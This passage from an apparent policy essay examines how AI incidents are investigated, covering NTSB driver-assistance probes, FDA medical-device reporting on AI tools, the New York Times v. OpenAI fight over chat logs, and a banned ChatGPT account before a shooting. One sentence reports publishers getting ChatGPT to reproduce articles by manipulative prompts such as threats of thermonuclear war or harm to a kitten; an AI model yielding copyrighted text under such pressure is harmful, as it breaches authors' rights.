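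A public body could also spread lessons between companies. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes problems that recurred across its investigations, such as drivers losing attention and systems that used steering-wheel contact to measure attention. A manufacturer that studied only its own crashes might have mistaken these for isolated failures. AI developers have the same difficulty with flaws like EchoLeak, since similar flaws probably exist in rival products.

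Separating the investigation from blame should make engineers more willing to talk, but I would not expect too much from it.

In Katy, the family had sued and prosecutors had charged the driver before the NTSB published any findings. The Mountain View report assigned no liability, but most readers would take "ineffective monitoring" as criticism of Tesla.

The United States has already tried something similar for cyberattacks. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB but without subpoena power. The board still got Microsoft to correct a public statement about how hackers had broken into its email service, though only after repeated questioning. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so an AI board would need a firmer legal footing as well as subpoena power.

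If there were too many AI incidents to investigate them all, an AI board could choose the cases likely to teach something, as the NTSB does. Tesla alone reported 2,439 crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and the NTSB has fully investigated only a handful of such crashes involving any manufacturer's cars. Choosing would be harder for an AI board, however, because a chatbot's bad medical advice is often harder to notice than a car crash.

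The lack of a standard recorder is a more serious problem. In a 2020 letter, NHTSA said it couldn't devise one test of the limits on where drivers use these systems because the systems differ widely and change through software updates. Both points apply even more to AI agents. Without a logging requirement, a board would face the same problem the NTSB had in San Antonio, where it had the power to demand a record but the car hadn't made one. The board would also have to secure a copy of the model within days, since a developer could retire the model long before a two-year investigation ended.

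Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Under the NTSB rules published on FindLaw, the agency can share one party's confidential information with the other parties but must protect it as far as possible. That compromise would be harder to maintain if an AI board brought in engineers from a rival developer, who would be among the few people able to check the first company's explanation.

The shortage of expertise is therefore harder to solve than secrecy. Sumwalt's letter cites Tesla's ability to supply qualified technical staff as a reason for making it a party, and the Ford investigations depended on Ford. An AI board would start out just as dependent on the developer. It could reduce that dependence by giving party status to outside evaluators such as METR, whose staff already know how to read model traces and don't work for a competitor.

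## Medical devices: the manufacturer investigates its own product

The NTSB runs its own investigations with help from the manufacturer's engineers, but when a medical device may have injured someone in the United States, the manufacturer investigates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, receives the company's report and publishes part of it. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to investigate every event it reports and assess what caused it.

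### From the hospital to the public database

On 18 January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses software to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain. Doctors discovered the result was wrong and sent the patient for urgent cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow, the manufacturer, investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this case from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports.

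The FDA usually hears about an injury like this from the manufacturer. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the reporting deadlines, which the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
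| Hospital | Malfunction that hurt nobody | Nobody, though it may tell the FDA | None |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to protect the public, or one of a kind the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |

Each deadline starts when the hospital or company becomes aware of the event, so the FDA can learn of an injury about six weeks after hospital staff do. Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary. Doctors' offices have no duty to report.

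The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires the hospital to pass on what its own documents show and what it learns from reasonable follow-up within the hospital, but doesn't require it to investigate further. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer has to report an injury if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device didn't contribute to it.

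Hospitals and manufacturers must keep a file on each event, even if they decide not to report it, and the file must include their deliberations about that decision (eCFR, *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*). FDA staff may inspect and copy these files. Hospitals must keep them for two years from the event, and manufacturers for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

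The rules cover the device's own log in much less detail. Part 803 doesn't expressly require a hospital to copy the log before staff use the machine on the next patient. The hospital often couldn't read the log anyway, because manufacturers tend to store logs in formats meant for their own service engineers. HeartFlow's software runs on the company's computers, so a hospital has only the scan it sent and the result it got back.

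The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* requires the manufacturer's report to state whether the hospital returned the device, and to summarize the evaluation or explain why there was none. These requirements suit a broken hip implant, which a laboratory can examine. With software, an investigator needs the version, settings and input from when the harm occurred, and a returned machine provides these only if nobody has changed them since.

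Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, most personal details and the hospital's identity. Readers get two short narratives, one describing the event and one giving the manufacturer's comments. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault. According to *Medical Device Reporting*, by the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, a plaintiff can't use the hospital's report in a private lawsuit. Like the ban on using NTSB reports in claims for damages, this protection is meant to encourage people to report.

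MAUDE lists the HeartFlow case as an injury, which looks right because Part 803 counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. Babic and colleagues think the listing was wrong, since the device didn't cause the injury. The bigger problem is that outsiders have only HeartFlow's account of the cause. HeartFlow employs analysts to check the software's output, so the mistake was probably still the company's.

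### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

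Most of the injuries allegedly happened because TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and cerebrospinal fluid leaked from another patient's nose. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued in Texas.

Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth in June 2022. The surgeon, Marc Dean, used TruDi while inflating a small balloon to widen her sinus opening. She claims in her lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" him, and that an injury to her carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. According to her lawyer, Dean's own records showed that he didn't realise how close he was to the artery.

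In May 2023, Dean used TruDi in a similar operation on Donna Fernihough. According to her lawsuit, her carotid artery "blew" and sprayed blood on an Acclarent representative who was watching. She had a stroke the same day. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", ignored Dean's warning about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

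Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injuries. It added that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Reuters couldn't verify the lawsuits' claims because protective orders cover the records that might support them, including Dean's. Dean had financial ties to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees from 2014 to 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said Dean couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

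Acclarent also says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. This affects the evidence as well as liability, because a distributor must keep records of incidents but doesn't have to report them. A manufacturer's 30 days to report start as soon as any of its employees learns of a reportable event, so they would start immediately if an employee saw the event in the operating theatre. The FDA's notice of a 2023 TruDi recall doesn't settle whether Acclarent was the manufacturer, because it lists the company under the combined heading "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer".

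### Why the reports can't show that AI was the cause

The annual number of reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in three years) to 25 (100 in four years). But the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates or measure changes over time. Several reports may also concern the same incident.

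Even a real increase in failures after 2021 wouldn't show which part of the system was failing. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the alleged injuries instead involved the displayed position of an instrument. A navigation system can get that position wrong without any AI, if it tracks poorly or lines up the patient with the scan incorrectly. But an update that added AI could have disrupted older parts of the software.

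The recall shows that TruDi had at least one location fault. In September 2023, four months after Fernihough's operation, Acclarent began recalling the system because it could display the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists software version 2.3.1. The recall makes the complaints about location harder to dismiss as coincidence, but it doesn't link the fault to AI or to the two strokes, which followed balloon procedures.

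To test the plaintiffs' claim, an investigator would need to know which version ran in each operation and whether the AI features were on. They would also need a log of the tracked and displayed positions to compare with the patient's scans. With these records, they could replay the operation with the AI switched off. MAUDE contains none of this, so if the evidence exists, the companies, the hospitals or the lawyers probably have it.

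### What studies of the reports found

Babic and colleagues made what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices already on the market. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microorganisms (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of the total.

The four largest product categories in the study's table contain 776 reports, or 82%, which doesn't support its statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. The concentration is still high, but it doesn't mean the two products are unusually dangerous, since their manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting.

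Many reports lack basic facts, and the reports on AI devices are worse than those on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, because the study's own counts give 65%. The locations are probably missing because Part 803 requires hospitals and importers, but not manufacturers, to report where the event happened. This omission is a problem for AI, which may work well in one hospital and poorly in another with different patients.

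MAUDE has no field for the software version or the algorithm's output. Either may appear in a narrative, and the device's identifying code can help determine the version, but searching thousands of reports for these details is unreliable because manufacturers choose whether to mention them. The problem codes also don't distinguish AI from other software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted reports published up to August 2024 using a standard set of 27 categories, one of which covers all software problems.

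Reuters found a similar gap in newer data. Of 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That is about 8%, but the share of failures that AI caused may be higher or lower. A hospital may not know that an algorithm was at fault, and a report that mentions software may be about a problem unrelated to AI, such as a frozen screen.

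Some failures would never appear in individual reports, however complete. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. The fault shows only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses. They suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on the device's performance and on changes to its training data and to how hospitals use it. That would help, although the manufacturer would still be reporting on its own product.

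Manufacturers' conclusions are also hard to check. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic may well be right, but nobody outside the company can confirm that without the heart recordings.

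The FDA could check more of these conclusions itself, since it can demand further information and copy a company's files, but its capacity has shrunk. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for assessing such devices were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. The government says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is recruiting. In March 2026 the FDA announced a new database that was due to replace MAUDE in May, but moving the reports won't add details that manufacturers never submitted.

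### Who else can get the data

A hospital usually owns or leases the machine, so it can keep the machine out of use after an injury. Its contract with the manufacturer largely determines whether it can read the log. If the contract doesn't guarantee an export in a readable format, the hospital may have to ask the manufacturer to interpret evidence about its own product. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urges buyers to settle in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is also recruiting hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

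Patients in the United States have a legal right to copies of the health records their hospital holds. This right covers device data in those records, but generally not the raw log on a manufacturer's server. In 2017 the FDA told manufacturers that they may give patients their own device data on request, but did not require them to. Someone with an insulin pump can often see its readings in an app, but an implanted defibrillator usually sends its data to the manufacturer, which passes it to the clinic.

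Hugo Campos, a Californian with an implanted defibrillator, spent years trying to get the data it collected. His doctor could see the data, but he couldn't. Trying to read it himself was legally risky because US copyright law generally forbids people to break digital locks, even those on their own medical data. Campos and several other patients and researchers asked for an exemption. The device industry objected that patients could get the information from their doctors and that extra communication with an implant could drain its battery.

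The Librarian of Congress, who decides on these exemptions every three years, sided mostly with the patients in 2015. The first exemption covered only implants and their monitors, and it let patients receive only the signals that the device was already sending. In 2021 the Librarian dropped both limits and allowed other people to act for the patient, so a researcher can now read the data if the patient agrees. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024.

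The exemption removes one legal threat but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to help. A patient still needs someone who can decode the format, just as the Key Largo plaintiffs needed someone to decode Tesla's data. The exemption also covers only a patient's own device, which probably rules out a hospital's navigation system, so Ralph and Fernihough would need discovery to get TruDi's logs. A separate exemption, created in 2021, lets owners get past digital locks to diagnose and repair medical equipment, and may be more useful to a hospital that wants to examine a faulty machine.

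### The European rule against altering the device

The European Union also relies on manufacturers to investigate, but it restricts what they can do to the evidence. Under Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems.

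Suppose a surgeon reports that a navigation system showed an instrument in the wrong place. To find out why, the manufacturer's engineer installs a new software version on the hospital's machine and checks whether the error goes away. The installation replaces the old version and may also erase the log or reset the calibration. Article 89 would require the manufacturer to tell the authorities first but not to wait for their permission, so an authority that wants a forensic copy has to act quickly.

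Article 89 restricts investigations, so it applies less clearly to an update meant as a repair. Article 87 partly covers repairs by requiring manufacturers to report a safety fix before carrying it out, except in an emergency. The exception makes sense, since nobody should leave a dangerous fault in an operating theatre to preserve evidence. But a routine update that installs automatically the night after an injury may fall under neither article. The safest course would be for the manufacturer to pause automatic updates on the machine and copy its software, settings and logs before installing the fix.

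Part 803 has no equivalent rule. A US manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a health risk generally has 10 working days after starting the correction to report it to the FDA. By then it may have replaced the software on every machine. The ordinary duty to preserve evidence still applies if someone is likely to sue, but a hospital that wants the original version may have to ask for it before the update arrives.

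## The New York Times v. OpenAI: deleted chats and the order to keep them

Unlike a hospital, which can keep a faulty machine out of use, The New York Times had nothing comparable to preserve when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users, which lawyers in the case call regurgitation. If ChatGPT did this, the evidence is in users' conversations, and only OpenAI has more than a handful of those.

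The Times itself produced the examples of copied text that it attached to its complaint. In a May 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) said that publishers had got such results only by manipulating ChatGPT, sometimes with threats of thermonuclear war or harm to a kitten. It also quoted the Times's lawyer, who had told the court that the examples weren't meant to show how an average user behaves. Only the chat logs can show what ordinary users received from ChatGPT.

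Several other publishers have also sued, including the Daily News, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. The publishers, called the News Plaintiffs in court papers, count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences in the dispute over evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Nobody was injured, but the alleged harm lies in ChatGPT's outputs, so the two sides have had to argue in public about how OpenAI stores, deletes and searches its logs.

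Judge Sidney Stein presides over the case in federal court in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and either side can ask Stein to overturn her orders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The publishers report that OpenAI engineers erased their search results |
| 22 January 2025 | Wang declines to make OpenAI keep all its chat logs |
| 13 May 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete |
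| June 2025 | Stein leaves that order in force |
| 26 September 2025 | OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ends |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified chats |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds the order for the 20 million chats |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to hand over 88 million more |
| 9 July 2026 | The publishers ask the court to penalise OpenAI |

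### The erased search results

The first public dispute was over training data rather than chats. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search it themselves in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in a single room in San Francisco. On 20 November the publishers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines.

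OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. The company says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, a change by OpenAI left the publishers unable to use their results, but the training data survived. The publishers therefore lost work rather than evidence. Keeping that work on their opponent's computer was still a poor arrangement, even if everyone behaved well.

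### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times had asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI replied the next month that it would keep following its privacy policies and that retaining every chat indefinitely wasn't feasible. According to OpenAI, the Times didn't object for another ten months.

When the publishers raised the matter in court in January 2025, Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". By May she still had no clear answer. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. It covered chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete. It applied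 only from then on, so it could not save chats that were already gone.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, rejected this argument because it assumes that deleted chats resemble the ones OpenAI keeps. She gave the example of a user who has found a way to get Times articles past the paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their chats. If enough users did that, a sample of the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

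How much rarer depends on two numbers. Suppose users delete a share d of all chats, and a deleted chat is k times as likely as a surviving one to contain copied text. If the rate among the survivors is p, the true rate is

(1 − d)p + dkp

With 5% of chats deleted and k = 5, the true rate is 1.2p, so the rate among surviving chats is about a sixth too low. With 30% deleted, the true rate is 2.2p, so the rate among surviving chats is less than half the true rate. OpenAI has told the publishers what share of chats it deleted, but the number is redacted in the public court papers.

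OpenAI called Wang's example pure speculation, since nobody had identified a real user who had done this. It offered to preserve the accounts of any users the publishers could show had generated relevant output. The publishers could make little use of this offer, because they would have needed the logs to find those users.

OpenAI's other, better offer was to provide two random samples, one of the chats it normally keeps and one that also included chats it would normally delete, so that experts could compare them. In return, the publishers would agree to end the preservation order, but they refused. Wang later ordered a sampling exercise anyway, using recent logs that OpenAI could still search. The publishers describe the result in their 2026 motion, but that passage is also redacted, so outsiders still can't tell whether the worry behind the May order was justified.

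Stein kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The order applied to new chats for about four and a half months in all.

### Did users have a right to have their chats deleted?

OpenAI mainly argued that the chats belong to its users, who had decided to delete them. People use ChatGPT to plan household budgets, write wedding vows and draft business plans, and they expected the chats they deleted to be erased. OpenAI compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email because a few messages might contain a copied article. One ChatGPT customer, Spark Innovations, tried to join the case to protect its trade secrets.

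This is a serious objection, though it proves less than OpenAI wanted. The duty to preserve evidence falls on whoever has custody of it, and a user who deletes a chat doesn't know whether it matters to someone else's lawsuit. Keeping a chat in a separate store is a smaller intrusion than letting lawyers read it, but it's still an intrusion, because stored chats can leak and OpenAI had promised to delete these.

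The argument from foreign privacy law got surprisingly little attention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed to pursue or defend legal claims. It is debatable whether that exception covers millions of strangers' chats in a New York copyright case. OpenAI didn't press the point hard in its May brief, writing only that keeping everything "complicates" its compliance with privacy laws around the world, not that it would break those laws.

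Wang didn't resolve the question either. She treated her "can't" or "would not" question as answered once OpenAI said it was taking steps to comply. But that statement shows only that OpenAI was technically able to keep the chats, not that European law allowed it to.

### The 20 million chats

The parties next disagreed about which chats OpenAI should hand over. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI spent the autumn retrieving the chats and removing identifying details. In October it said it would hand over only those relevant to the publishers' claims, and each side accused the other of misrepresenting what they had agreed.

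OpenAI's case rested partly on the publishers' own estimate. When arguing for a bigger sample, they and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats contained relevant output, which is 200 to 1,200 chats in 20 million. In a letter to Wang on 14 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99% of the sample was therefore irrelevant. The publishers answered that 14% to 24% of chats might be relevant, because a study of ChatGPT use had classed that many as "seeking information". OpenAI replied that this category would include asking how to poach an egg, and it was right that the category is far too broad.

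Wang's better reason for wanting the whole sample was that chats that don't reproduce any articles bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, as the National Law Review explains. Fair use permits some copying without a licence, and one factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that don't compete with newspapers, the publishers need to see what people use it for. Anyone calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also needs to count the chats in which it didn't.

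The sample is much more useful for estimating the overall rate than for finding out what happened to individual works. If it is random, even 200 relevant chats would give the overall rate to within about 14% either way. But the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and a few hundred chats, or even 1,200, would give no information about what happened to nearly all of them.

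#### Is removing names enough?

Wang's *Order* of 7 November said that producing the chats wouldn't violate users' privacy because OpenAI had "exhaustively" de-identified them and a protective order already limited who could see them.

OpenAI had the stronger argument about de-identification. Its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. According to two sworn statements from the company, it isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies or medical details. Someone who knows the user might still recognise them from those details. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had resisted handing over 82,150 chats from its own staff's use of OpenAI's models, and that Wang had sided with the Times. The legal privilege that protects journalists' reporting explains part of the difference in treatment,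 but not why a stranger's finances should get less protection than a newspaper's.

The protective order is a stronger safeguard because it binds the people who read the chats. OpenAI added technical controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant material. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant emails, even under a protective order. In a letter of 12 November, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

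Wang also relied on a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records. That case was a weak precedent because, as OpenAI noted, Anthropic had offered to hand over its whole sample, so the judge never had to decide whether users' privacy should prevent the disclosure.

#### Who should run the search?

OpenAI proposed to find the relevant chats itself, using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for chats that share runs of n consecutive words with the publishers' articles. For the remaining chats, the parties could use classifiers to label each chat by topic without anyone reading the text. In its objection filed with Stein on 10 December, OpenAI (2025) complained that Wang had never acknowledged this proposal.

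The offer was a reasonable way to protect privacy, and the search would probably have found most word-for-word copying. It would have been much worse at finding close paraphrases, or made-up stories that ChatGPT attributed to the Times. The publishers would also have had no way to measure what the search missed. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) describes such offers as "control-shifting" because one party chooses the tools, the index and the rule for what counts as a match.

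Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. He found that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI had relied on a decision about wiretaps, but Stein thought the privacy interest of OpenAI's users was weaker than in that case, because they had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning makes sense for the 20 million chats, which came from those OpenAI had kept, but it applies much less well to deleted chats, which OpenAI would not normally have kept.

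### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, while its objection was still pending. According to the publishers, OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing a month later. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust" and had warned in November that a wholesale production would need extra protection. It supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

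OpenAI had also assembled two sets of de-identified chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. The publishers say the larger set existed by June 2023. OpenAI opposed handing over the sets, arguing that they were unrepresentative and added nothing to the 20 million.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million further logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are valuable because they show how the model behaved without the filter, but they can't replace the earlier 20 million. The publishers say the 88 million contain no chats in which ChatGPT fetched live articles from the web to answer a question, a practice that is a separate part of their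 case.

The publishers say OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the set of 78 million had been available on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had spent months opposing production of data it had already made available. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either didn't know what it had produced or hid the data there. Carelessness seems at least as likely as concealment, but either way the publishers didn't know they had access to the data.

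### The motion for sanctions

In their motion of 9 July 2026, the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying some logs, making others unsearchable and concealing tools that could have searched them. "OpenAI lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court," the Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much of the evidence for these accusations is sealed, including most of the testimony from Vincent Monaco, the OpenAI engineer on whom the motion relies.

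The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats after the lawsuit began, along with nearly all logs from its API. They also say that deletions continued after the order of 13 May 2025, and that more than a million chats chosen for the sample of 20 million disappeared before OpenAI could produce them. OpenAI substituted other chats for these and for another 731,402 that it lost to a "processing error". Together these come to about 1.7 million chats, or 9% of the sample, though elsewhere in their motion the publishers put the total at 10% and "over two million".

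OpenAI keeps about 30 days of chats in a searchable form. It then compresses the ones it retains and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain visible. The publishers say OpenAI has compressed logs at least 24 times since the lawsuit began, covering tens of billions of chats. Compression doesn't destroy anything, but nobody can search the text until OpenAI decompresses it. The cost of doing so is redacted.

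In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no way to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' content. In May, Monaco swore that OpenAI's systems had no mechanism for searching a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and that the company would have to design one. According to the publishers, Project Giraffe already had tools for searching training data, removing personal details from chats and testing outputs for copied text. They say that OpenAI admitted this only when Monaco testified a second time, in April 2026.

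The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's outputs systematically drew on and repeated their articles. They also want their legal costs paid and the jury told about the deletions.

OpenAI denies the accusations. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its conduct routine for a heavily litigated case.

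By early December 2026 the court had not publicly ruled on the motion. Wang has criticised OpenAI several times, but she has not gone nearly as far as the publishers. Most of her words in this table come from the publishers' motion, which naturally quotes her harshest remarks.

| Issue | What the court has said |
|---|---|
| Monaco's first testimony, January 2026 | A finding that objections and his resulting answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning; Wang ordered him to testify again |
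| Redactions in the 20 million chats | Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing |
| Whether OpenAI obeyed the order of 13 May 2025 | Wang called this "an ongoing issue" in February 2026; no published finding |
| Whether OpenAI concealed its search tools | No published finding |
| Whether OpenAI deleted logs to keep them from the publishers | No published finding |

According to a press report reproduced by the copyright blogger Currier, Wang said she might impose fines or recommend treating some of Monaco's answers as admissions, depending on how he did the second time.

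The publishers will probably find it hardest to prove that OpenAI deleted chats to deprive them of evidence, which Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest penalties. OpenAI's users did much of the deleting, under a published policy, and the company had told the Times in writing that the deletions would continue. The accusation that OpenAI disobeyed the May order is more dangerous for the company because the penalties for disobeying a court order don't require that kind of intent. The outcome of the dispute over the search tools depends on exactly what OpenAI said it couldn't do.

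### What "cannot be searched" means

OpenAI's statements about searching may all have been literally true. In May 2025 it was referring to more than 60 billion compressed records, 3,000 times the size of the sample it later offered to search. In the same brief it disclosed that it could search the last 30 days of chats and had already run simple text searches on them to find accounts connected with the lawsuit. It said this method couldn't handle all of the publishers' articles, even for a single month.

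The publishers' best reply is that OpenAI didn't need to search 60 billion records at once. It could have searched each month's chats before compressing them and kept whatever matched. Whether that was practical depends on what the Giraffe tools could do in 2024 and how much it would have cost to adapt them. OpenAI's engineers knew this, but the publishers had to guess which questions to ask. In June 2025 the publishers asked about a Giraffe dataset they believed contained an analysis of regurgitation in real chats. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the "belief was mistaken". The dataset may have contained only the chats, with the analysis stored somewhere else. If so, the lawyer could give that answer accurately without disclosing that the analysis existed.

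A company that says it can't search its logs may have no tool for it, may have one that is too slow, too expensive or would miss some matches, or may not want to search. Wang's question about "can't" and "would not" was a good one, but she put it to OpenAI's lawyers, who had to rely on what the engineers told them. A judge could get a more useful answer by requiring a sworn list of every search the company has already run on similar data, with the date, the tool and the number of records. Such a list might have revealed Project Giraffe in 2024.

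A log that nobody can search is hardly more useful to an investigator than a deleted one. The Key Largo plaintiffs could ask Tesla for a particular file because they had found its name and hash in the wreckage. A publisher, or anyone else harmed by what a chatbot told a stranger, has no file name to ask for and needs a way to search the logs.

If the company holding the logs has to run the search, outsiders can at least test it. They could add 1,000 invented chats containing known passages to the logs without telling the company which ones. If the search found 700 of them, it would be catching about 70% of that kind of copying, so 140 real matches would suggest about 200 real cases. The invented chats would have to resemble real ones, including in how they paraphrase, and the test would have to happen before the company compressed or deleted the logs.

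## Chat logs after deaths and violence

When a chatbot's user dies or kills someone, lawyers know whose conversations they need, so they don't have to read 20 million strangers' chats, as in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. They argue about who may have the user's chats, how much of them the public may see, and what the company knew at the time.

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

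### The banned account and the second one

One of the lawsuits over the shooting is on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl who was badly injured. It alleges that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). It also alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account.

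OpenAI agrees that it considered telling the police. According to Global News, OpenAI says it decided against this because the account showed no imminent and credible risk or planning of serious physical harm to others. The flag's label includes the word "planning", which seems to contradict that explanation. But the label may cover everything from violent fiction to real plans, in which case it doesn't show that anyone found a plan.

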